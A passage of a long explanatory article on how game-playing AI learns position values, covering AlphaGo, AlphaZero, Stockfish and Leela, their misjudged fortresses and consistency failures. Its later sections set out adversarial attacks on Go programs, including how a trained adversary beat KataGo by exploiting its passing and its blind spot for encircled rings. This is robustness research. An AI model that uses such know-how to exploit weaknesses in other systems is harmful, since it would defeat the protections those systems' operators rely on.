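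## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: value networks trained on self-play

Two decades after NeuroChess, Google DeepMind trained the value network of its Go program, AlphaGo, on tens of millions of games the program played against itself. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned from self-play alone.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon had shown in the early 1990s how well self-play could work. Its network started with random weights and chose the highest-scoring move for each side, while temporal-difference learning adjusted the weights. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reports that the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board played as well as his earlier program, which had learned from expert games.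 Tesauro then added hand-made features, and a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

TD-Gammon's scores were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro explains that this did little harm because the positions a program compares on one turn are very similar. The network tends to score them all too high or too low by about the same amount, so their order stays right.

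He also thought the dice helped, because they kept taking the program to new positions. He warned that in a game without chance, a program that plays itself might see only a narrow range of positions and learn "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go.

### What AlphaGo's value network predicts

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The number of stones each player has is a poor measure of who is ahead, and before AlphaGo nobody had written a good evaluation function for the full board.

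*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo's value network. Its input is a stack of 49 grids, each the size of the board. Some mark each side's stones, and others show how many empty points are next to each group or how recently each stone was played. The last grid shows which colour is to move. The output is a single number between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and +1, a certain win, so 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning.

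AlphaGo's policy networks give each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained one to predict the moves of strong amateurs, then improved a copy through self-play until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. The value network predicts the result if this improved copy plays both sides from a given position. If Black can win only through a sequence that the copy would never play, the correct prediction is a loss for Black, even though Black would win with perfect play.

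For each training position, the loss is the squared difference between the output v and the actual result z:

$$(z - v)^2$$

If v is 0.6, the loss is 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a defeat.

During a game, AlphaGo's tree search scores each new position in two ways. It applies the value network, and it also runs a playout, in which a much simpler and faster policy plays both sides to the end of the game. The score it passes up the tree is

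$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

where z is now the result of the playout and λ is 0.5. Silver and colleagues rated versions of the program that differed only in this step. The mixture reached 2890, playouts alone 2416 and the value network alone 2177. They suggest that the two methods complement each other, because the network estimates the outcome of games between strong players, while a playout gives the exact outcome of one game between weak players. An error in the network also has less effect when the playouts don't share it. If the network scores a lost position at +0.4 and the playouts from there average −0.4, the search treats it as even.

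### How the network memorised games

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete human games from an online server. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions from games outside the training set. A network that always output 0 would have an error of 1. The network had partly memorised the results of the training games instead of learning what makes a position good.

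The cause was that the positions depended on each other. The server's collection held 29.4 million positions from only 160,000 games, or about 184 per game. Consecutive positions differ by one stone, and all the positions from one game have the same result. Suppose Black won a game that began with an unusual arrangement of stones in one corner. Those stones may stay on the board for the next 150 positions, so a network that links the arrangement to a Black win gets all 150 right. In a new game, the same arrangement is almost no help in predicting the winner. The collection therefore contained only 160,000 independent results.

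To fix this, Silver and colleagues generated more than 30 million new games by self-play and took one position from each, so recognising a particular game helped the network with only one position. For each game, they chose a random move number between 1 and 450. The policy network that imitated humans played up to that point, the program then made one random legal move, and the stronger policy network played the rest for both sides. The training set included only the position just after the random move, along with the game's final result.

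| Training data | Error on training positions | Error on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The gap between training and test error fell from 0.18 to 0.008. The drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the test positions in the second row also come from self-play games, whose results may be easier to predict than those of human games. But Silver and colleagues also tested the network trained on self-play on positions from human expert games, where it was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 fast playouts.

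The random move also helped by giving the network examples of positions that good players avoid, each with the result of strong play from there. But each game contained only one such move, so positions reached after several strange moves in a row remained rare.

### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee won the fourth game, in which he had White and was behind when he played move 78 in the centre of the board. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo replied with a mistake on move 79 and resigned after 180 moves.

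NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying on Twitter during the game that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" on move 87. AlphaGo had been losing for eight moves while its value network still scored the game as a likely win.

Move 78 may not have been sound, although commentators called it brilliant. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, went through the game again and concluded that the move didn't work. If he was right, AlphaGo still had a good reply, and its 70% estimate may have been fair until it chose the wrong reply. In that case, the serious error was in its scores for the positions after move 79, which its own search led it to.

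David Silver, who led the research, told reporters that self-play made it hard to say where AlphaGo would have "holes in its knowledge", and that DeepMind could not easily find them with internal tests. The news site beSUCCESS quotes him as adding that a strong player might be able to push AlphaGo into one. Lee did this by making the position complicated, without knowing that the value network would misjudge it.

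Aja Huang, another of AlphaGo's developers, discussed the mistake at Leiden University that June. According to notes in a forum thread by wineandgolover, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, his slide listed possible causes. The right answer may have been too deep in the tree, which Huang compared to the horizon effect, or the value network may have been weak because its training set had too few similar positions. Both can contribute, since a search that stops short of the answer depends on the network to detect the danger. Huang said that the latest version found the correct reply to move 78. One listener got the impression that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program for longer.

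The version of AlphaGo that beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie in 2017 learned from games that earlier versions had played against themselves. Okun reported in the American Go E-Journal that, by DeepMind's measurements, it could give the version that played Lee a head start of three stones.

### The AlphaZero training loop

Later in 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which Scientific American describes as a single network that knew nothing about Go at first and learned by playing itself. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, as well. Its network has two outputs, a value V for the position and a probability π for each move. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, set out the training loop:

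1. For each position in a self-play game, the program runs a fixed number of visits of Monte Carlo tree search. The network's move probabilities serve as the priors, and its values score the positions at the bottom of the tree.
2. The program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities. If 100 visits divide 20, 70 and 10 among three moves, the simplest version gives 20%, 70% and 10%.
3. It stores the position with these probabilities, chooses its move at random according to them, and continues until the game ends.
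4. It labels every stored position from that game with the final result z, as seen by the player to move.
5. It trains the network on random samples of stored positions, then plays new games with the updated network.

The loss for one position adds two parts:

$$(V - z)^2 - \sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

The first part trains the value on the result, as in AlphaGo. The second trains the network's move probabilities to match those from the search. If the network originally gave the three moves 50%, 30% and 20%, the second part is about 1.14. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly.

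The search usually improves on the network's first guess because it examines the positions that follow each move. In the example, it found that the second move led to positions with better values. The network learns to suggest that move immediately, so the next search can use its visits to look further ahead. The game results also improve the values the search depends on.

AlphaZero also reversed two of AlphaGo's design choices. It labels every position in a game with the same result, a practice that had led AlphaGo's network to memorise games. This probably does less harm in AlphaZero because new games keep replacing old ones in its training data. It also uses no playouts, so its search relies entirely on the network to score unfinished positions.

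### Errors that the loop corrects and errors that it leaves

Self-play can correct the score of an overrated position, as it did when NeuroChess overrated having its queen in the center. If the network scores a position at +0.8 for White and Black then wins, the game is labeled −1 and the squared error is 3.24. After training on enough such games, the network gives the position a lower score, and White's search stops choosing moves that lead to it.

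In *Playing With, and Against, Computers* (Communications of the ACM), Silver reports that this process worked well on AlphaGo's known errors, which the team called delusions. He describes a collection of 100 positions that AlphaGo had misjudged, all of which AlphaZero got right without training that targeted them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same errors in roughly the same order.

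This is strong evidence that self-play can correct many errors. But the team compiled the collection from AlphaGo's mistakes, so it could not show whether AlphaZero had different ones. Self-play can correct an overrated position only if the position comes up and the other side then finds the refutation. Either condition can fail because both sides use the same network.

When the network overrates a position for White, it also underrates it for Black. In self-play, White tries to reach the position and Black tries to avoid it, even though Black would win there. If Black always has another move that looks acceptable, the position never comes up and training never corrects the score. An opponent playing Black who knows the position is winning would enter it willingly.

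AlphaZero adds some randomness to its choice of moves, so self-play sometimes reaches positions that the network rates as bad. This covers single unusual moves well, but it rarely produces a long plan made up of them. If a plan needs five moves that are each played only 1% of the time in self-play, the whole sequence will occur about once in ten billion games.

Even when the position comes up, Black may not find the refutation. If the network gives the winning reply a very low prior, the search may hardly examine it. White then wins, and the label of +1 reinforces the mistaken score. Tesauro warned about this kind of self-consistent error.

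### Adding one or two meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors in positions that self-play would almost never produce. They added one stone, or one of each colour, to positions from real games, in places where the additions made no difference. They then checked whether a program that had evaluated the original position correctly made a serious mistake in the new one.

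Lan and colleagues used KataGo, with 800 visits per move, to decide which added stones made no difference. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay inside territory that one side already controlled and changed KataGo's estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points compared with a pass. The program's new move counted as an error if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The program's original move also had to remain good after the stones were added, and the new move had to be bad even without them. Because the extra stones might mislead KataGo too, they made it consider the best move from the original position.

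In one example, Black can kill a large white group with a move at the bottom of the board. When the position has two extra stones in distant places, KataGo with 50 visits saves four of its own stones instead and gives up far more territory.

An average game had about 600,000 altered positions, and running the examiner on all of them would have taken too long. To look for value errors, Lan and colleagues first ran the program under test, which takes much less computation. A position counted as an error only if the program's estimate differed from the examiner's by at least 50 points and the examiner's estimate had changed by at most 10 from the original position. The program's estimate for the altered position therefore had to be at least 40 points away from the examiner's estimate for the original, and checking this ruled out more than 99% of the candidates.

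Lan and colleagues tested the networks of four Go programs, without search, on positions from 99 games, some between professionals and some involving earlier versions of AlphaGo. They added up to two stones to a position and counted an attack on a game as successful if it worked on at least one position. The attacks produced a losing move in 92% of games for KataGo and in 96% to 97% for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, and a badly wrong value in at least 98% of games for every program. KataGo, the strongest of the four, beats Leela Zero more than 99% of the time, but errors in its values were easier to find than errors in Leela Zero's.

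Search helped, but only once the number of visits was large enough. They tested this with KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

| Visits per move | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Wrong value, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

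The rise from 84% to 100% is only three games, but a few visits clearly did not protect KataGo. If the right move has a very low prior, a short search may never try it. By 50 visits the success rate was falling quickly. A serious match allows far more search. The AlphaGo that played Lee examined about 100,000 moves per second, according to Okun.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the altered positions. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and after longer discussion they agreed about the rest. They could confirm all of the program's losing moves as mistakes when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search, because the search had removed the most obvious errors.

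Many of these mistakes depended on the order of the moves. The networks take recent moves as input, and Lan and colleagues found that they relied too heavily on the last one. In the example with the white group, KataGo's network chose the right move in the same position when the most recent move in its input was White's last real move instead of an added stone. Averaging the network's move probabilities over two orders of the same moves reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

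Lan and colleagues could not get a program to enter these positions during a game, because the two-stone attack requires both the opponent and the program to waste a move. The experiment therefore showed that such errors are common just outside normal play, but not whether an opponent could use them to win.

### Approximate value iteration

Boige and colleagues tested how accurate AlphaZero's values are in two games small enough for a program to play perfectly. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Hex, they try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons, which was seven by seven in these tests. A perfect solver gave the true value of every test position.

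They compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration, a much simpler method that uses no tree search in training. It has only a value network, and it takes its target for each position from the scores one move later:

$$y(s) = \max_a \left[R(s,a) - \gamma V(s_a)\right]$$

Here s_a is the position after move a, R is the result if the move ends the game and 0 otherwise, and γ discounts later results. The minus sign is needed because V scores each position for the player to move, who is now the opponent. If three moves lead to positions worth 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1 to the opponent, and γ is 1, the target is 0.5. In self-play the program makes a random move 30% of the time and otherwise makes the move with the best score.

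Value iteration and AlphaZero used the same kind of network, the same number of training examples and the same number of updates. In both games, value iteration learned more accurate values than AlphaZero did with any search budget from 32 to 512 visits per move. Their different training targets may explain part of the gap. AlphaZero learns from the results of games between imperfect players who sometimes explore, while value iteration assumes the best next move, which is closer to the definition of true value. Value iteration's many random moves may also have prepared it better for the test positions, some of which came from random play.

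The winner's curse would normally push these targets too high. Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns limit this, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier. They did not test this explanation, but training was stable in all 20 runs for each game.

AlphaZero's less accurate values did not make it play correspondingly worse. With 512 visits per move, it slightly outscored value iteration, which looked only one move ahead, in Connect Four (by 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1), but lost to it in Hex by 0.38. When Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's search and move probabilities but replaced its values with those from value iteration, it made fewer errors against the perfect solver at every search budget.

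Boige and colleagues also removed AlphaZero's move probabilities and had it choose Connect Four moves by minimax search over its values alone. It played better with deeper search but stayed well behind value iteration, which suggests that AlphaZero normally relies on its guided search to compensate for inaccurate values. In artificial games with long, narrow trees, value iteration again had more accurate values but a smaller advantage in play, which they explain in the same way.

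In Othello and 9x9 Go, value iteration looking one move ahead lost to MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program that used 200 visits per move. But MiniZero became stronger in both games when its search used the values from value iteration instead of its own.

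## Stockfish and Leela: positions that the strongest chess engines misjudge

Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, the two strongest chess engines, are open-source programs that score positions with a neural network and play far better than any human. Leela's networks were trained on self-play games, as AlphaZero's were, while Stockfish's were trained largely on the scores from earlier searches. Both engines have misjudged positions that many human players can assess correctly.

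### Stockfish's small network

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand. Its replacement was a neural network design that Nasu (2018) introduced for shogi in *EUNN* and called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". An ordinary processor could run the network about as fast as the weighted sums in the best shogi programs. Unlike a weighted sum, the network can give the same arrangement of pieces credit in some positions and not in others.

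Each input combines the square of a player's own king with the type, colour and square of one other piece. The chess version that Näf, in *NNUE*, describes has 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs for each player. At most 30 of them equal 1 in any position, and the rest are 0. Each input has its own list of weights, and the first layer adds up the lists for the inputs that equal 1. A move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update the old sum:

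$$v(q) = v(p) - \sum_{j\ \text{switched off}} W_j + \sum_{j\ \text{switched on}} W_j$$

Here p is the position before the move, q is the position after it, and W_j is the list of weights for input j. Nasu's lists had 256 numbers each. If a knight moves from g1 to f3, one input switches off and another switches on, which takes 512 additions and subtractions for each player's sum. Adding up 30 lists from the beginning would take about 7,700. When a king moves, all of that player's inputs change, so the program has to recompute that player's sum. It also recomputes the later layers after every move, but in Nasu's network these had only about 17,000 weights, compared with 32 million in the first layer.

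The first Stockfish networks learned from scores that searches of moderate depth had given to millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 rating points over the handwritten formula. The training program can also use the results of games:

$$\text{target} = \lambda \times \text{search score} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{result}$$

Both quantities run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network learns only from searches when λ is 1 and only from results when λ is 0.

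Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in 2024 and added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in 2026 and no longer has the second network, which had performed poorly in some positions. Its developers used a Leela network to rescore all of its hundreds of billions of training positions, so Stockfish may inherit some of Leela's misjudgements.

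### Leela's larger network

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. It predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and gives each move a prior for Monte Carlo tree search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 191 million parameters that needs 7.6 billion operations to evaluate one position. This version made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger than an older type of network of similar size did, and Leela beat Stockfish with such networks in several online tournaments.

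Leela Chess Zero's page *Transformer Progress* (2024) calls this generation of networks BT4. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026) still started from a released BT4 network, though TalkChess forum users had been testing a successor, BT5, since December 2025.

An engine with a larger network can search fewer positions in the same time. In an early comparison, cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* gave speeds of about 50 million positions per second for Stockfish with NNUE and about 40,000 for Leela. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second.

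Stockfish also skips most moves. Its developers' Stockfish FAQ explains that at a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considered on average only about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available at each half-move, for a total of about 1.5^50, or 640 million, positions. As a result, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth.

### Fortresses

In a fortress, such as Zappa's against Rybka, the side with less material cannot be beaten. Suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king, in the corner where the pawn would promote. If the corner is not the colour the bishop moves on, White can never drive the king out. Shannon's formula puts White four points ahead, but the position is a draw. Engines can look up endings this small in tables of exact results, but with more pieces on the board they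 have to rely on their evaluation.

Stockfish's developers scale its score so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. A fortress scored at +3.00 therefore looks like a probable win. Search has trouble correcting this because White can keep making harmless moves without losing the extra material. The search may not detect the draw until it reaches the limit of the fifty-move rule.

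That limit can be 100 half-moves away. If an engine considers an average of 1.5 moves at each half-move, a search that deep would need about 4 × 10^17 positions, or roughly 26 years at 500 million per second. If the players had already made 20 moves each without a capture or a pawn move, 60 half-moves would remain and the search would take about 74 seconds. These estimates are rough because the number of moves considered varies with the position, but they show why an engine may report a large advantage for a long time before suddenly reporting a draw.

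Training does not reliably correct the score either. Suppose a search gives a fortress a score of 0.9 and the game is drawn, which counts as 0.5. With a weight λ of 0.75 on the search score and 0.25 on the result, the training target is 0.8, which is still much too high. Self-play also produces few fortresses, because the defending engine avoids positions it scores as lost.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested Leela on fortresses and on altered versions with pieces added or removed. Even with a million visits, the best network failed on some of these positions. In many cases Leela had not searched the right move enough, and in others it chose the right move but misjudged the position.

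Stockfish has a more direct remedy, called correction history. If the search finds that the network's scores are too high in positions with a certain pattern, the program lowers its scores for other positions with that pattern. The developers write that this and other refinements to the search help Stockfish 18 evaluate fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but they give no figures. The method suits errors that many similar positions share, but the search must first find evidence that the scores are wrong. Crystal, an engine derived from Stockfish, includes code specifically for detecting fortresses.

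### Penrose's position

In 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose publicised a position that looks hopeless for White. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a lead of 29 points by Shannon's count. But the pawns trap Black's king, queen and rooks on one side of the board, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares and all of White's pawns are on light ones, so the bishops can't capture anything. White can draw by moving the king only on light squares until the fifty-move rule ends the game. Taking a rook with a pawn would free Black's other pieces and lose the game for White.

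Zahavy and colleagues gave this position to an AlphaZero they had trained. Its network predicted a win for White, but after a million visits its search predicted a loss. The network also gave the drawing king moves about the same prior as the losing moves. In a related position where White's only two legal moves both drew, the network again predicted a win for White, but search corrected this to a draw.

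They then tested AlphaZero on a "Penrose set" of 53 fortresses and similar positions, and on a "Challenge set" of 15 puzzles that require several correct moves. To find out why it failed, they let some versions start self-play games from the puzzles, without telling them the solutions:

| Training | Penrose set solved | Challenge set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.64% | 11.76% |
| Self-play starting from the puzzles | 96.23% | 76.47% |
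| Self-play starting from some puzzles, tested on the others | 88.24% | – |
| Self-play starting from one Penrose position, tested on another | 11.76% | – |
| Self-play from the puzzles, with extra exploration and changes to the fifty-move counter | 100% | 94.11% |

These programs were trained only briefly and were weaker than the published AlphaZero. Still, the same kind of network could learn to score almost all of these positions correctly once its training games included them. What it learned carried over to other puzzles in the set, but much less well from one Penrose position to the other.

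### A team of varied players

Zahavy and colleagues also tried to solve such puzzles without training on them. They trained ten AlphaZero players that shared one network, with an extra input to indicate which player was choosing the move. The first player, player 0, learned only from the results of games. The others also received a reward for placing their pieces differently from the teammate whose play was most similar:

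$$r = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{\ell}\right)^3\right)\,\phi\cdot(\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

ψ_i describes where player i's pieces stand on average, ψ_j does the same for the most similar teammate, and φ describes the board after the move. If player i puts knights on the edge more often than its teammate, another knight move to the edge raises r. The distance between the two averages is d. The reward falls to zero when d reaches a chosen distance ℓ and changes sign beyond it, which keeps a player from becoming so unusual that it plays badly.

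For each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and a rule then picked one player's answer. Among the players whose estimated values were within a set margin of the highest, the main rule picked the one with the lowest estimate. With estimates of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.40 and a margin of 0.05, it would pick the player with 0.60. This protects slightly against the winner's curse.

With 100 million visits per position, the team solved 9.16% more puzzles than player 0 on a set of 200 that chess enthusiasts had collected because engines found them hard. On the Penrose set it solved 0.61% fewer, a difference within the margin of error. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of the ten players solved it, the gains over player 0 were 15.79% on the first set and 4.41% on the Penrose set, so some players found answers that the rule failed to select. The team did solve two notoriously difficult Penrose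 positions, but variety among the players helped far less with such positions than training on them did.

The team also played AlphaZero from 74 openings that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen because they favour one side, with 400 visits per move. Player 0 was about 30 rating points stronger than AlphaZero, and the team was about 50 points stronger. The program picked the team's player for each opening using the results of 499 other games in that opening, so the 50-point figure applies to openings that the team has already played many times.

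### One value, two scores

To show that an engine misjudges a fortress, someone must first establish the position's true value. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this by comparing positions that must have the same value. If Leela scores one at +0.8 and the other at 0, at least one score is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

They used four checks. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Swapping the two sides' positions should give the same score for the player to move. If a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it. It should also stay nearly the same after the engine's recommended move, because the engine is supposed to have found the best play. Leela's scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and with 400 visits per position they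 differed this often:

| Check | Positions tested | Difference above 0.1 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%. Stockfish also failed all four checks on some positions, both with its neural network and with the handwritten evaluation it still had at the time.

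Giving Leela eight times as many visits reduced its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the largest differences. Against Leela with 1,600 visits, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of rotated and reflected positions, compared with 0.01% in a random sample. Random testing can greatly underestimate how many failures a deliberate search will find.

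Later tests of Stockfish were more favourable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Méndez and others that found inconsistencies on every check applied to more than 40,000 positions. Martin and others reproduced these at the original depth of 10 half-moves. Inconsistencies were far less frequent when they searched deeper, used positions from actual games and tried other versions of the engine. For each position, they also found a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. However, an engine that scored a fortress at +3.00 in every orientation would pass these checks and still be wrong.

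Hu and colleagues applied similar checks to six general-purpose language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They removed the pawns from 500 positions, rotated each board by 180 degrees, and asked the models to score both versions. They used only pairs that Stockfish 16.1 scored within 0.8 pawns of each other. No model's two scores were within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal. The average difference between the two scores looked much better for some models because it left out pairs without two ordinary scores. For one model, it covered only 32 of the 500 pairs. These language models were evaluating positions directly, which is a very different task from an engine's search.

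### How much rare positions matter

Many of these positions hardly ever arise. To reach Penrose's position, Black would have to promote two pawns to bishops instead of queens. Positions without pawns are also rare in master games, and Fluri and colleagues had to generate theirs artificially.

The other checks used positions from real games, but with very little search. At 40,000 positions per second, Leela makes 400 visits in a hundredth of a second. In 100 seconds it could make 10,000 times as many. If failures kept falling with more search at the rate Fluri and colleagues measured, they would become 130 to 4,300 times rarer. By that estimate, isolated inconsistencies should seldom decide a serious game.

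Fortresses are harder to dismiss, because they do arise in ordinary play and deeper search may not correct their inflated scores. A misjudged fortress can also affect a game that never reaches one. An engine choosing between a winning endgame that it scores at +2.5 and a fortress that it scores at +3.0 will head for the fortress, and may give up the win before its search detects the mistake. It usually loses half a point this way, since the side with more material can still draw, but it can lose the game if it takes risks to avoid the draw, as Rybka did against Nakamura.

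How often a position arises also depends on the opponent. Engines that play each other have no particular reason to aim for blocked positions, but a person who knows the weakness does. Zahavy and colleagues note that people have succeeded this way less often as engines have improved, though Nakamura more recently used similar tactics to draw against Mittens, an online chess bot.

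## The attack on KataGo

Nakamura and other players found the weaknesses of chess engines by trial and error. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, although beginners can beat the adversary.

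### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it could not see the network's weights. KataGo did not learn during the attack.

In self-play, the search uses one network to predict both sides' moves. Wang and colleagues instead used the adversary's network only for the adversary's turns. On KataGo's turns, the search picked a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's network. Suppose a plan wins if KataGo ignores a threat and loses if KataGo answers it, and KataGo's network gives ignoring it a 70% probability. About 70 of every 100 visits then end in a win, so the search values the plan at about 0.7. A search that assumed the best reply would value it near 0 and drop it. The adversary can therefore find plans that work against KataGo but not against good play.

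This method predicts KataGo's moves using only its network, not its search. A slower version runs KataGo's full search at every point where KataGo would move. It predicts the moves much more accurately, but multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

The adversary's network was small and started with random weights. It needed only about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network uses to evaluate a position. The adversary would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues trained it on a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. For their main attack, they began with a very early version of KataGo's network, without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. Once it could beat the latest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits per move to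 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance to the next step.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the estimated figure for KataGo's own training. The adversary played about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Its training used more computation per game than KataGo's because its later opponents searched so much. About halfway through training, it was already winning 94% of its games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits.

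### The first attack and the scoring rules

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. People then agree on which stones are dead, or unable to escape capture, and remove them before counting. Programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board as it stands. Players get a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in an area that touches only their stones. KataGo's version also removes dead stones, but only from areas that the other side would keep even if it never moved again.

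The adversary took one corner and left KataGo the rest of the board, except for a few weak adversary stones there. KataGo could have captured them easily. Instead it passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The corner counted for the adversary, but the empty points in KataGo's area counted for neither player because they touched stones of both colours. Against KataGo without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games, and its training took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, and on average it predicted a win by 135 points.

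Many Go players were unimpressed. Critics in the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued that KataGo would have won these games under the rules people use, and that the adversary had exploited a technicality. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who later joined the team, made a similar objection in a Reddit thread that xutw21 started. Pelrine suspected that the attack exploited the way KataGo's documentation described the rules more than it exploited KataGo itself.

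Tony Wang, the paper's first author, replied on LessWrong that the team had used rules from KataGo's training. According to the paper, KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting close variants. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and none of the rules of this type that it has ever supported would have given KataGo the win. The team had also switched off the option that makes KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents.

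These facts rebut the objection that KataGo was playing a different game. The LessWrong discussion also raised a stronger objection, that a little search fixes the weakness and hardly anyone runs KataGo without search. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts the limit of the attack at around 8 visits per move. At that level, the adversary won 88% of its games when it ran KataGo's full search to predict KataGo's moves, but only 15% with the faster method. It could not beat KataGo at 32 visits or more. The team's first paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), had reported that the adversary won more than half the games at close to superhuman settings, but the later tests used settings more like those of real matches.

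Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass until its own secure territory was the only place left to play. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. A new adversary, trained against the patched version, learned to exploit a much more serious weakness.

### How KataGo loses a ring of stones

Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the opponent must fill them all to capture it. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. Players may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless it captures something. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both and cannot legally fill either one first.

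The new adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. In this simplified diagram, K is a KataGo stone, A is an adversary stone, and the dot and the star are empty points:

```
A A A A A A A
A K K K K K A
A K A A A K A
A K A . A K A
A K A A * K A
A K K K K K A
A A A A A A A
```

KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, and more of the adversary's stones surround the ring. The ring's only liberty is the star. If the adversary plays there, it captures all 16 stones in the ring. KataGo can't save them by playing there first, because the ring would then have no liberties and the group in the middle would still have one, at the dot. Rings in actual games are larger, and the attack worked only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

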